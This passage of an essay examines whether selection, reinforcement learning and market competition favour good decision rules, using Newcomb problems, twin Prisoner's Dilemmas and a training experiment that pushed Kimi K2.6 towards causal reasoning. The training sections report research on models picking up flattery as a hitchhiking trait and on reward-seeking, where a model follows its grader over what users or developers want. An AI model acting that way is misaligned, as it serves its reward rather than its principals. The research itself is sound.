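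But this distribution doesn't show which rule is better. The same is true at any resting point where several rules survive. A type's share stays constant only if it earns the average payoff, so all the survivors have the same V(d) on the distribution found there. Even an FDT agent that knew that x was 30 per cent and wanted the highest payoff would be indifferent between repaying and keeping.

Mutation breaks the tie, but the resulting difference in earnings is uninformative. If one newborn in a thousand switches to the other type, the shares spiral inwards to a point very near the old one, where repayers earn about 0.009 more than keepers. This only makes up for the repayers' net loss from switching, since repayers are more common and more of them switch away.

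A defender can still say that survivors rank above the rules that died out. At the resting point, a helper who never helps anyone earns 0, while readers and non-readers both earn 1.7, so selection sorts rules into two groups. This is probably the strongest conclusion the argument supports in the example, and it holds only if every absent type died out because its payoff was too low.

Chance can also remove a type. At the second stage of the cycle, only about one receiver in 100,000 is a keeper, so in a population of 10,000 receivers the last keeper would probably have died by then. Reading would then prevent no losses, so readers would disappear as well, leaving receivers who always repay and helpers who never check. On the distribution those receivers now face, repaying earns 7 and a single mutant keeper would earn 10, so the only surviving rule is worse than the one that died out.

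### Success and opportunity

Survivors may also have done well for reasons unrelated to their decision rule. Causal decision theorists say this of one-boxers, who they think did better because they had better options. Ian Wells's *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* illustrates this with a problem called Bluecomb, in which an observer puts $1,000,000 in an opaque box for agents with blue eyes and nothing for anyone else. A blue-eyed agent takes only that box and gets $1,000,000, while a green-eyed agent also takes a transparent box containing $1,000 and gets only the $1,000. In a population of just these two types, the habit of leaving the $1,000 behind would spread along with blue eyes.

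If agents inherit their eye colour and their decision rule separately, some blue-eyed agents will take both boxes, get $1,001,000 and replace the rest. Selection can thus separate a good rule from a lucky trait, provided that one occurs without the other often enough. Wells treats Newcomb's problem as another Bluecomb, in which the predictor rewards a property of the brain that one-boxers tend to have. If that property could occur without one-boxing, two-boxers who had it would spread too, and the predictor would lose its accuracy. The success of these mimics would remove Newcomb's problem from the distribution of problems.

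Wells's own test case gives every agent the same opportunities. A fair coin decides whether a box holds a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill. The agent must take the box, but can choose whether to pay $3,000 or nothing for it. Before choosing, it can look at a light that depends partly on the contents of the box and partly on a prediction of its choice, or it can pay $2,000 to avoid looking. A CDT agent looks, takes the box for nothing and gains $1,000 on average. An EDT agent foresees that if it looked, it would regard paying $3,000 as better news than paying nothing, whatever the light showed. It therefore pays $2,000 to avoid looking and loses $1,000 on average.

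If a population met both this problem and Newcomb's, with a predictor right 99 per cent of the time in the latter, EDT agents would still outcompete CDT agents whenever Newcomb's problem made up more than about 1 in 490 of the cases. On Wells's view, they would do so only because predictors give EDT agents better opportunities. Selection favours higher payoffs whether they come from better opportunities or better choices, so anyone who shares Wells's view of rationality can't infer a rule's merits from its survival.

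### Several stable populations

A settled population may be only one of several that could have arisen. Dekel and colleagues showed that every strict equilibrium is stable when preferences are hidden, and Skyrms's dilemma has two stable outcomes at intermediate levels of assortment. In the coordination game used earlier, two A players earn 6 each and two B players earn 2 each. Members of an all-A population meet only A players, so always playing A is the best rule for the distribution of problems they face. Always playing B is likewise best in an all-B population. The survival of B therefore shows that B does well among B players, but A would also have done well among A players.

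Weighting the two populations by how likely each is to arise requires a probability distribution over starting shares, which selection doesn't supply. With random matching and hidden types, for example, A spreads only if more than two-thirds of the population play A at the start. If we assume that every starting share is equally likely, selection leads to B two times out of three.

The contest between choice principles in random games has the same difficulty. Galeazzi and Franke found that, without mutation, the three surviving principles persisted in proportions that depended on the initial population. We could therefore infer something about the initial population from how common each principle is today, but not which survivor is best.

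### Fitness and what agents want

Even if a population did settle on a single surviving rule, the rule would be good for fitness, but its followers may want something else. Fawcett and colleagues distinguish biological from economic rationality, and some of their examples show how the two can differ. A sick animal that could recover at once may do better to wait if conditions are harsh, because fighting an illness takes resources. On one theory of the placebo effect, a sugar pill works as a sign that conditions have improved, so the body starts fighting the illness. A patient who only wants to be well would have preferred to recover earlier.

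The modest version of the argument handles this objection better. It takes only the frequencies from selection and lets the theorist score each outcome by what the agent values. These scores can break ties in fitness. At the resting point of the readers and repayers, 30 per cent of helpers read, and repaying and keeping are equally fit. If a receiver values help at 20, although help adds only 10 to its fitness, repaying is worth 17 to it and keeping is worth 14. If it values help at 5, repaying is worth 2 and keeping is worth 3.5.

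The two rules are equally fit, so survival doesn't contribute to these rankings. The rankings are also advice for only one receiver at a time. If all receivers valued help at 20 and followed the advice, everyone would repay, readers would decline, and the 30 per cent figure behind the advice would no longer be correct.

### When the problems change

The remaining premise is that future agents will face the same problems as past ones. Fawcett and colleagues argue that natural selection tends to produce rules that do well in the situations an animal normally meets but may look irrational elsewhere. Food often comes in clumps, so an animal that has just found some has good reason to expect more nearby. A gambler who expects a winning streak to continue may be applying the same rule to independent events. Honeybees that have learned to expect a 50 per cent sugar solution abandon a 20 per cent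 solution more readily than bees that have known only the weaker one. In nature, a change like that carries information about what will come next, but in the standard laboratory procedure it doesn't.

Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015), in *Irrational choice and the value of information*, gave starlings a choice between options that gave a reward with different probabilities after a delay. When the birds learned immediately after choosing whether they would get the reward, they strongly preferred the option with the lower probability and so lost rewards, although they could not use the information. When they learned this only just before the outcome, the preference disappeared.

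The preference would have made sense if the birds could have acted on the information, as a predator does when it abandons a hopeless chase. Suppose a full chase lasts 10 seconds and new prey is always available. A predator catches one kind of prey half the time and another kind a fifth of the time, but with the second kind it knows after one second whether it will succeed. If it has to finish every chase, it makes 5 catches per 100 seconds with the first kind and 2 with the second. If it can abandon the chases that will fail, a chase after the second kind lasts 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8 seconds on average, so it makes about 7 catches per 100 seconds.

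A change in how often existing kinds of problem occur can be enough to reverse a ranking. Galeazzi and Franke note that their average payoffs depend on how often each type of game occurs. Among cautious agents, those that minimised regret did best across their random games. In one game of the kind they drew, two A players earn 1 each and two B players earn 2 each, while in a mixed pair the A player earns 10 and the B player 3. Cautious regret minimisers play A, because the most they can miss out on is 2, compared with 8 if they play B, so they earn 1 against each other. A cautious agent that values its own payoff plays B, because B's worst result is better, and earns 3 against a regret minimiser. If this game became common enough, the regret minimisers would start to lose.

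The intensity of competition can also change. *Evolutionary selection pressures give rise to risky preferences in value-based decision-making* (2026) suggests that risky preferences may become competitive when selection pressure increases, and that the best strategy for a lone agent may not be the best among many competitors.

The best defence of this premise is that selection in varied environments produces rules general enough to work in new ones. This has some support. *The roots of rationality*, by Bhui, Dorst and colleagues, reports that theorists have derived both the classic axioms of choice under uncertainty and the rules of Bayesian updating from evolutionary models. But it also cites the "no free lunch" theorems, according to which every assumption a learning method relies on is misleading in some environment. An animal that learns which patch of ground is rich can cope with patches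 it has never seen, but it still assumes that a rich patch will stay rich for a while. This kind of flexibility helps with features that varied in the past, but not when something that was always constant changes.

Finding out what the past distribution was is also a problem. Fawcett and colleagues recommend a form of reverse engineering, which starts from a puzzling bias and looks for the features of an environment that would make it useful. This is a reasonable way to explain behaviour, but it would be circular as a way to justify a rule. Even the rule of picking the alphabetically first act does best on some distribution, so finding a distribution that suits a rule is no evidence that the rule is good.

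Fawcett and colleagues recognize that several environments may explain the same bias, and they ask for predictions that could fail. They expect many biases to be stronger in species that live on clumped, short-lived food than in grazers. Researchers have found contrast effects like the honeybees' in bumblebees, starlings and various mammals, but not in goldfish, toads, pond turtles, chickens or pigeons. To test whether environments explain the difference, researchers would need to measure how food varies for each species. They could also breed fruit flies or nematodes for many generations under a chosen pattern of change. They would then know the distribution of past problems, as a developer who chooses an AI system's training problems largely does. But they would still need separate evidence that later problems will resemble the past ones.

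## Which decision rules training rewards

A developer's choice of what to reward can favour one decision rule over another, even when the developer knows exactly which problems an AI system will meet in training. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries different acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy so that well-rewarded acts become more likely. A policy gives the probability that the agent will choose each act in each situation.

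### How training resembles selection

To train a language model this way, developers usually have it write several answers to the same prompt, score each one, and raise the probability of those that score above the group's average. If p is the probability of some kind of answer, r its average reward and r̄ the average reward of all answers, then in the simplest case

dp/dt = k · p(r − r̄)

where k depends on the learning rate. This is the replicator equation, with probabilities in place of population shares and reward in place of fitness.

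The equation predicts real training runs fairly well. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) measures each reward in standard deviations from its group's average. The average reward should then rise in proportion to the spread of rewards within groups, so progress slows as the answers become equally good. With k estimated from one run, predicted and actual gains had a correlation of 0.79 across 318 runs. The equation also predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common under different reward functions, using only measurements from before reinforcement learning began.

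A second result from evolutionary biology covers traits that nobody meant to reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that training obeys the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970. Let s measure how much of a trait an answer shows, and let ω be the factor by which a training step multiplies that answer's probability. For any trait that one can judge from the text alone, the change in its average level is

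Δs̄ = Cov(ω, s)

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and a training step multiplies the probability of correct answers by 1.2 and of wrong ones by 0.8. If 30 per cent of the correct answers and 10 per cent of the wrong ones flatter the user, the share of flattering answers rises from 20 to 22 per cent, although the reward depends only on correctness. Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model that answered arithmetic questions that came with a user's hint. Only correct answers earned a reward. The covariances, summed over 100 updates, closely matched the change in how far wrong hints swayed the model.

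A decision rule can spread in the same way. If answers that contain causal reasoning earn more reward than other answers, causal reasoning becomes more common, whether or not the developer cares about it. A trait that appears in none of the answers can't spread, however much reward it would have earned. For the same reason, FDT needed mutation to take over from CDT in Topper's simulation.

Training only partly resembles selection in a population, because it changes one network instead of copying separate individuals. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) treats the competitors as patterns of computation inside the model, which can gain or lose influence over what it does. These patterns share the same network, so reinforcing an answer to one prompt may also change the answers to others, whereas a hawk's success at hunting mice doesn't change how existing hawks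 build nests.

Natural selection also copies the whole agent, whereas training usually credits individual acts. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) observes that training loops carry forward the instances whose actions earn rewards, and that customers likewise give the next job to the instance that completed the last one. In both cases, whether an instance survives depends on its own action. Training that compares acts under a nearly constant policy therefore resembles the first of Greene's two experiments on Newcomb's problem, which varied the act and held the prediction fixed.

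### Learning against a predictor

A value-based learner estimates the reward that each act brings, usually chooses the act with the highest estimate, and sometimes tries the others. In ordinary problems this leads to the best policy. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies such learners in environments that respond to the agent's policy as well as to its acts.

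The paper's practical example is a self-driving car. Suppose its developers let it choose at random each day between careful and aggressive driving, and find that careful days go better. Other drivers don't know which kind of day it is, so they treat the car the same way on both. Once careful cars are common and people know how they behave, other drivers may cut them off more often. The experiment would then have overestimated the benefits of always driving carefully.

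In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 5 and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. The predictor knows the agent's policy but not how each random choice will turn out. If the agent takes only the opaque box with probability x, the predictor fills that box with probability x. One-boxing then earns 10x on average and two-boxing earns 10x + 5. The average for the whole policy is

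x · 10x + (1 − x)(10x + 5) = 5 + 5x

The best policy is to take one box every time, which earns 10. But at every x, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one, so the learner takes both more and more often, and its average reward falls towards 5.

The general theorem uses ratifiability, which Skyrms applied to populations. Suppose a learner's reward estimates become accurate if its policy settles, and it ends up choosing only the acts with the highest estimates. Then it can settle only on a ratifiable policy, meaning that every act it still chooses has the highest expected reward given that policy. If another act had a higher expected reward, the learner's estimates would eventually reflect this and it would start choosing that act, so its policy would not have settled. Bell and colleagues show that three standard methods, Q-learning, SARSA and Expected SARSA, produce accurate estimates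 if the environment's response varies continuously with the policy, the learner never stops exploring, and its learning rates are suitable.

A learner that stops exploring must meet a weaker condition. The acts it still uses must be equally good, but an act it has abandoned may be better. Any policy of always choosing the same act, including always one-boxing, meets this condition. A learner that gave up two-boxing early, perhaps after an unlucky run, could keep earning 10 because it never found out that two-boxing would earn more at its current policy.

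Predictors that foresee the act itself have the opposite effect. Bell and colleagues point out that Newcomb's problem becomes an ordinary learning problem if the predictor foresees each act with fixed accuracy, even when the agent randomises. With the original prizes and a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time, the learner would find that one-boxing is followed by far more money on average, and would learn to take one box.

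The same learner thus ends up with EDT's choice when the predictor foresees its act and CDT's when the predictor knows only its policy, although it only averages the rewards that followed each act and doesn't reason about evidence or causes. The choices differ because a foreseen act carries information about the contents of the box. If the predictor knows only the policy, the act is a random draw that adds no information once the policy is fixed.

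### When learning doesn't settle

Games against copies resemble the version with a predictor that knows only the policy. Bell and colleagues note that when the opponent in a symmetric game uses the agent's policy, a policy is ratifiable exactly when it forms a Nash equilibrium with itself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, only defection is ratifiable, even against a copy. In the earlier coordination game, always playing A and always playing B are both ratifiable, so a learner could settle on either, as a population could.

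A ratifiable policy exists whenever the environment responds continuously to the agent's policy, but a learner may be unable to reach it. In Death in Damascus, an agent chooses between Damascus and Aleppo, and Death, who knows the agent's policy, waits in one of them. The agent gets 10 for escaping and 0 for dying. Death goes to each city with the same probability as the agent, so the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. This is also the best policy, with an average reward of 5.

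A learner that nearly always takes the act with the highest estimate can't keep to an even mixture. While it favours Damascus, Death is nearly always there too, so Aleppo eventually looks better. The learner then switches to Aleppo, and so does Death. As the learner explores less and less, its average reward falls close to zero, even though choosing by coin toss would earn an average of 5. Learners whose choices shift gradually with their estimates can do better. In simulations of a similar problem, Bell and colleagues found that such learners reliably reached the best mixture, provided they became decisive slowly enough.

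That remedy doesn't always work. Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three acts in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose each act a third of the time, but learning pushes any nearby policy further away. They proved that a broad class of learners, including the gradual kind, almost surely never settles on that policy. They also simulated a game of Rock-Paper-Scissors in which a win earns 1, a loss costs 10 and the opponent shares the agent's policy. The learners kept switching between the three acts, some of them in longer and longer cycles.

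These failures come partly from assigning values to acts. A learner could instead try always one-boxing for a while, then always two-boxing, and compare its average rewards, which would be 10 and 5. Bell and colleagues report that earlier studies of learners that value policies as a whole usually found convergence to the option with the highest evidential expected utility. Comparing whole policies amounts to Greene's second experiment, in which the agent's whole theory varied. This is practical with two policies, but a large network has far too many to try separately.

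*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that judges each policy by its expected reward in the worst case the agent considers possible. The agent chose the best policy in Newcomb's problem, where agents using classical decision theories did worse. So far this is a proof of concept for problems in which an agent repeatedly faces a single choice under the same conditions.

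### Which act gets the credit

Bell and colleagues left open what happens with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of acts directly and are the usual choice for language models. For two copies in a Prisoner's Dilemma, the answer depends on how the developer assigns credit, as a calculation made here with the earlier payoffs (7, 1, 10 and 4) shows. Each copy cooperates with probability x, and they draw their acts independently. Each then expects to earn

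7x² + x(1 − x) + 10(1 − x)x + 4(1 − x)² = 4 + 3x

so both do best if x is 1.

Suppose first that training credits each act with the reward of the copy that performed it. As before, defecting earns 3 more than cooperating whatever x is, so the slope is −3. Training therefore pushes x towards 0, where each copy earns 4.

Now suppose that training credits both acts with the average of the two rewards. That average is 4 + 3x, and since a change in x changes both acts, the slope is +3. Training pushes x towards 1, and the copies end up with 7 each. The model, game and payoffs are the same in both cases, so the difference in outcome comes from the rule for assigning credit.

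The slopes differ by 6, the amount that one copy's cooperation adds to the other copy's reward. Under individual credit, training attributes this 6 to whichever act the other copy performed. That copy gets the benefit whether it cooperated or defected, so the benefit favours neither act.

Training can also follow an intermediate rule that credits an act with the reward of the copy that took it plus a fraction w of the other copy's reward. Cooperating then earns 6w − 3 more credit than defecting, so cooperation grows when w exceeds one half. An altruistic agent needed to give the other player's reward the same weight to cooperate in this game. Here the training process applies that weight, and the resulting model might reason in any of several ways.

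Individual credit can also favour cooperation if the copies' random draws are linked. Suppose that with probability ρ the second copy repeats the first one's act, and otherwise draws its own. Cooperating then earns 6ρ − 3 more than defecting, so individual credit favours cooperation when ρ is above one half, the same threshold as for assortment. Identical weights aren't enough to link the draws. If two copies have the same x but draw separately, individual credit affects them just as it would two unrelated players with the same x. Without any randomness, the copies would always match, but training would have no differences between answers to reinforce.

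### When the overseer's theory decides

Developers can also have an overseer, either a person or a program, judge an act without waiting for its results. *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld 2019) analyses an agent whose only goal is a high score from such an overseer. The overseer scores each act by estimating how much the act achieves. This involves two decision theories, the one the agent uses to pursue a high score and the one the overseer uses to calculate the score.

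Suppose an overseer scores an agent on Newcomb's problem, with a predictor that is right 90 per cent of the time, and sees only which boxes the agent takes. An overseer that uses EDT's conditional probabilities scores one-boxing at $900,000 and two-boxing at $101,000. A CDT agent then takes one box, because its act causes the score even though it doesn't affect the contents of the box. An overseer that uses CDT's probabilities assumes the $1 million is equally likely to be there after either act, so it scores two-boxing $1,000 higher, and even an EDT agent takes both boxes.

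If the overseer sees how much money the agent received and uses that amount as the score, the overseer's own decision theory no longer matters. In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent then takes both boxes, while an EDT agent takes one.

| Overseer bases the score on | Theory that determines behaviour |
|---|---|
| **The act alone** | The overseer's |
| **An outcome that settles how much the act achieved** | The agent's |

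Oesterheld proves this for every combination of CDT and EDT. The value-based learners in Bell and colleagues' Newcomb problem belong in the second row because their reward is the payoff itself. Their own method of estimating rewards therefore shaped what they did.

Once an agent has acted, causal and evidential theorists agree that the best estimate of what the act achieved comes from ordinary conditional probability. In Newcomb's problem, for example, both accept that agents who take both boxes usually leave with only $1,000. But if an overseer scores acts by these accurate estimates, an agent judged only on its acts behaves as EDT recommends. An overseer who accepts CDT and wants the agent to follow it therefore has to give scores that misstate what the agent probably achieved.

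A developer who wants the overseer to settle such questions should therefore have it score acts before it sees their consequences. Oesterheld notes that this makes the scores less accurate and may slow learning. Many real overseers would base their scores on both acts and outcomes, and the developer would then need to make both theories agree.

The proofs assume that the agent already has a model of the world, makes a single decision, and follows either CDT or EDT in pursuit of its score. They do not cover the dependence between copies that run the same program, although Oesterheld expects the results to extend to it. They show which theory governs an agent of this kind, but not whether training would produce such an agent.

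### Training a model against its twin

In August 2026, researchers tested the effect of individual credit on Kimi K2.6, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They wrote 32 prompts, each a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma against another instance with the same weights and prompt. Each player earned 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. A lone cooperator lost 1, while a lone defector earned 2 in half of the prompts and 10 in the other half.

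Some prompts described rival shopkeepers, fishing boats or ministries with arms budgets. Others asked for a haiku, with points that depended on whether it mentioned a river. None used terms such as "prisoner", "defect" or "decision theory", but the model reliably recognised the dilemma.

For each prompt, the model wrote 16 answers. Each answer's grade was the average number of points its act would have earned against the acts in the other 15, and training reinforced answers with above-average grades. In the prompts where a lone defector earned 2, a defecting answer scored 17/15 (about 1.13) points more than a cooperating answer from the same group, whatever the mix of the two. The researchers trained the model for 70 steps, until its behaviour stopped changing.

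In sample answers to the shopkeepers' prompt, the model argued at steps 1 and 35 that an identical instance would make the same choice, and it kept its price high. At step 70, it still noted that the other shopkeeper was identical, but it cut its price because that was better whatever the other shopkeeper did.

Training also changed the model's views about decision theory. When asked which theory was correct, the trained model chose CDT 3.4 times as often as the original model did, across 1,000 samples. On 130 questions from a benchmark of attitudes to decision theory, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. The net shift was about a third of the answers that had originally agreed only with EDT.

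The effect went well beyond the training problem. Only 3 of the 24 questions concerned a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, while 7 involved a predictor, 8 involved several parties, 3 were Stag Hunts and 3 were abstract. But the effect was far from complete. One question told the model that one-boxing was about nine times as popular as two-boxing on the forum LessWrong, then asked it to choose between EDT and CDT. The share of answers favouring CDT rose from 12 to 25 per cent, so most still favoured EDT.

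The researchers compared the trained model with the same model before training, but not with one given as much training on dilemmas with shared credit or on unrelated tasks. Such a comparison would show whether individual credit caused the shift or whether long practice with game theory was enough. Four of the prompts also told the model that its choice had no direct effect on the other's, which may have encouraged causal reasoning. In an earlier run, the model had dismissed LessWrong's users as amateurs when it chose CDT, but the researchers' further tests found no general rise in hostility towards them.

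It is uncertain how much this matters for models in ordinary use. The researchers think it very unlikely that developers train such models in environments so close to a twin dilemma. More general training with several agents may involve far more practice, but the push towards CDT may be weaker and noisier, and other training might easily override that push. The researchers designed the experiment to make the effect as easy as possible to observe, and they have no good estimate of its size elsewhere.

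One possible countermeasure is to teach a model, before this kind of training, to choose the policy it would want all its instances to follow. If a lone defector earns 2 points, that policy is always to cooperate, so there are no defecting answers to reinforce. But if a lone defector earns 4, the best shared policy is to cooperate 75 per cent of the time, and training could then reinforce the defecting answers in the other 25 per cent. Half of the prompts offered a lone defector 10 points, which makes the best shared policy to cooperate only about 56 per cent of the time. In those prompts, even a model that reasoned as FDT recommends would have produced defecting answers for training to reinforce.

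Developers could also instruct the model to reason causally during the dilemmas, hoping that it will associate this reasoning with the instruction and drop it afterwards. The researchers warn that this could backfire by producing more of the behaviour that training reinforces.

### Behaviour, stated views and the rule in use

The experiment measured what the model did in training and what it later said about decision theory. Neither is direct evidence of the rule that produces its choices. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of an agent rewarded for collecting a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so running to the right and looking for the coin produced the same behaviour. The agent learned to run to the right.

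A model that defects against its copy need not follow CDT. With the payoffs 7, 1, 10 and 4, an EDT agent that knows its own probability of cooperating, x, learns nothing about the copy from its own act, so it defects. Uncertainty about x changes this only if it is large enough. If the agent considers every x from 0 to 1 equally likely, cooperating raises its estimate that the copy will cooperate to two-thirds, and defecting lowers it to one-third. Cooperating is then worth 5 and defecting 6, so it still defects. It cooperates if it knows that x is either 0 or 1 but not which. Defection could also come from a learned habit or, as with people, from different values.

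The models' stated views are no more conclusive. The original Kimi called cooperation in a twin dilemma irrational in none of 20 samples, while the trained model called it irrational in 18 of 20. Yet when the researchers asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, the trained model answered no every time, often after concluding that cooperation is rational. A model with one fixed view of the dilemma would probably not answer the two questions so differently.

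The model might also pursue reward itself. It would then defect under individual credit and cooperate under shared credit, if it knew which applied, so it could look like a follower of either theory. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for working out which traits become more common in training and why. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

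Suppose, for example, that each training step multiplies the odds of using a successful strategy by 1.1, and that a general strategy, which works in every environment, starts out 1,000 times rarer than a habit that works in only one. After 100 steps in that one environment, both have grown by the same factor, so the general strategy is still 1,000 times rarer. If the 100 steps are instead split evenly among ten environments, each with its own habit, each habit grows only 2.6-fold over its 10 steps, while the general strategy grows almost 14,000-fold over all 100. The general strategy ends up about five times as common as any of the habits.

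This assumes that what the model learns in one environment carries over fully to the others. *Physics of RL*, which describes a toy model with the same tendency, finds that enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at first. A comment on *Physics of RL* says that varied training favours general patterns, provided that updates to them transfer between environments.

The argument also applies to decision rules, since "choose the act with the best effects" covers far more problems than "cut the price at the fair". But variety alone doesn't determine which general rule training selects. If all the environments give individual credit to independent copies, causal reasoning and reward-seeking both succeed in all of them.

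The evidence on reward-seeking is mixed. Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of a training run and taught each one that its grader rewarded one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader rewarded. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate this with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models differ in many ways, so comparing them doesn't show whether variety in training was responsible for the different results.

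Similar tests could help identify a decision rule. In a dilemma where the stated points favour defection but the model has learned that its grader rewards cooperation, a reward-seeker should cooperate, while a CDT agent that wants the points should defect. The researchers could separate CDT from EDT by using a predictor that foresees the act itself, including any random choice. An EDT agent takes one box in that problem even if it knows its own policy exactly, while a CDT agent takes both. Seven of the answers that Kimi changed from EDT to CDT involved a predictor, which is some evidence of a shift towards causal reasoning. But these were questionnaire answers, and the researchers did not test whether Kimi would also give up a reward by taking both boxes.

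## Market competition between artificial agents

After training, an AI agent also has to attract users, and the firms that rely on it have to stay in business. Milton Friedman thought this kind of pressure would leave only firms that act as if they were maximising profit, whatever their managers are thinking. In his argument, a firm that happens to act this way gains the resources to expand, while others lose theirs. If Friedman was right, we could predict how commercial AI agents will end up behaving without knowing how developers built them.

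Alchian (1950) argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* that markets keep firms that make a profit, even if it isn't the largest possible, so a firm only has to do better than its actual competitors. Blume and Easley (2007) note in *Market Competition and Selection* that selection can't favour profit-maximisers if there aren't any.

Alchian also gave luck a large role. In an example he took from the mathematician Émile Borel, two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A firm's long survival is therefore poor evidence that it has a good decision rule, unless we know how many firms started out and what risks they took.

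When profits are uncertain, even maximising their expected value can bankrupt a firm. Blume and Easley describe a model by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner in which owners maximise the expected value of their dividends. These owners withdraw everything above a certain reserve, so a long enough run of losses eventually bankrupts the firm. Firms that keep more of their earnings have some chance of surviving forever.

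### Expected wealth and growth

A simple bet shows how maximising an average can lead to ruin. Suppose an agent can bet repeatedly at even odds and wins 60 per cent of the time. If it stakes a share f of its wealth each round, its expected wealth rises by 0.2f per round, so staking more always looks better on average. Its long-run growth depends instead on the average logarithm of the factor by which its wealth changes:

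g(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f)

| Share staked | Expected gain per round | Log growth per round | Expected wealth after 100 rounds | Wealth after 60 wins and 40 losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A fifth** | 4% | +0.020 | 50 | 7.5 |
| **Half** | 10% | −0.034 | 13,800 | 0.03 |

Both agents start with wealth of 1. The agent that stakes half has a huge expected wealth only because a few extremely lucky histories raise the average. With the usual number of wins, it loses nearly everything. The Kelly rule chooses the stake that gives the fastest long-run growth, which here is a fifth. An agent that maximised expected wealth would stake everything and go bankrupt at its first loss.

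Competition can therefore favour a rule that doesn't maximise expected wealth, but this may take a long time. Suppose 1,000 agents stake half their wealth on each bet, another 1,000 stake a fifth, and each agent makes ten separate bets. About 167 of those that stake half will win at least eight times and end with more than 6.4 times their original wealth. An agent that stakes a fifth would have only 6.2 times its original wealth even if it won all ten bets. Users who chose the AI trading agents with the most wealth at this point would spread the rule of staking half, which would eventually ruin them.

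An owner with many agents might avoid ruin by pooling the agents' winnings after every round. If a thousand agents made independent bets, the pool would grow by close to the expected 10 per cent a round. But copies of one model may well reach the same conclusion about the same event, and would then win or lose together.

### Which traders survive

In a market, the odds change with other traders' beliefs and wealth. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) works through a case in which one of two events, A or B, happens in each period. Traders can buy one claim that pays out if A happens and another that pays out if B happens. All traders save the same share of their wealth, and each divides its savings between the two claims according to the probabilities it assigns to A and B. The price of the claim on A is then the average of the probabilities that traders assign to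 A, weighted by their wealth.

Suppose A happens 60 per cent of the time. One trader knows this and another thinks it is 75 per cent. If they start with equal wealth, the claim on A costs 0.675. After 60 occurrences of A and 40 of B, the accurate trader is 224 times as rich as the other, and the price has fallen almost to 0.6. The wealth of the agents in the table differs by the same factor, because staking half at even odds amounts to putting 75 per cent of one's wealth on winning and 25 per cent on losing.

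An agent might stake half because it is overconfident or because it is bold. At fixed odds, both reasons lead to the same losses. In a market of this kind, only overconfidence is fatal. As accurate traders get richer, prices approach the true probabilities, and eventually no favourable bets remain for a bold trader to overdo. Blume and Easley show that attitudes to risk don't affect who survives, provided that

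- traders can bet on every possible future event, which economists call having complete markets,
- the economy's total resources stay within fixed limits, and
- every trader maximises expected utility and would never risk ending up with nothing.

The last condition excludes the agent that maximises expected wealth. If all three conditions hold and traders are equally patient, those with correct beliefs end up with all the wealth. If nobody's beliefs are correct, the wealth goes to those whose beliefs are closest to the truth, and prices stay wrong.

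Differences in patience can reverse this result. Let β be the weight a trader gives to the next period relative to the present, which in this example is also the share of its wealth that it saves. A trader's survival index is ln β minus a measure of how far its beliefs are from the truth, and any trader whose index is below the highest vanishes. For a belief of 75 per cent when the true probability is 60 per cent, the measure is 0.054. If the overconfident trader saves 98 per cent of its wealth and the accurate one saves 92 per cent, their indices are −0.074 and −0.083. The overconfident trader therefore takes over, and the price settles at 0.75.

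*If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) shows that accurate traders can also lose when markets are incomplete. Optimists may push an asset's price so high that accurate traders prefer to spend more now and save less. This is the best choice given their preferences, but it gradually reduces their share of the wealth. In an economy that grows or shrinks fast enough, attitudes to risk matter again, and traders with worse beliefs can win.

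Agents that prepare for the worst case, like the infra-Bayesian learner that did well in Newcomb's problem, survive in some markets but not others. Scott Condie studied traders that consider a whole set of probabilities and choose whatever does best under the least favourable one. If the economy's total resources are certain, such traders can survive alongside traders with accurate beliefs, but they have no effect on prices. If the total is uncertain and the truth lies well inside their set of probabilities, they vanish.

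The results for firms are less favourable to Friedman. Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, model firms that can grow only by reinvesting their earnings. Under reasonable conditions, only profit-maximisers survive, but the economy need not become efficient. As firms grow, prices change, and so does the ranking of firms by profitability. The system can cycle indefinitely, as the readers and repayers did. If firms can also raise money from investors, a firm that doesn't maximise profit can survive while investors with mistaken beliefs keep funding it.

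### Delegates with different goals

These models assume that no single trader or firm can influence the others by committing itself. When there are only a few competitors, an owner can gain from a delegate whose goals differ from the owner's, as Heifetz and colleagues noted. John Vickers gives an example in his 1980s paper *Delegation and the theory of the firm*. A firm is deciding whether to enter a monopolist's market. Once it enters, the monopolist would earn more by accommodating it than by starting a price war, so a threat to fight isn't credible. But if the monopolist's manager cares about more than profit, the manager might fight anyway, and a rival that knows this stays out.

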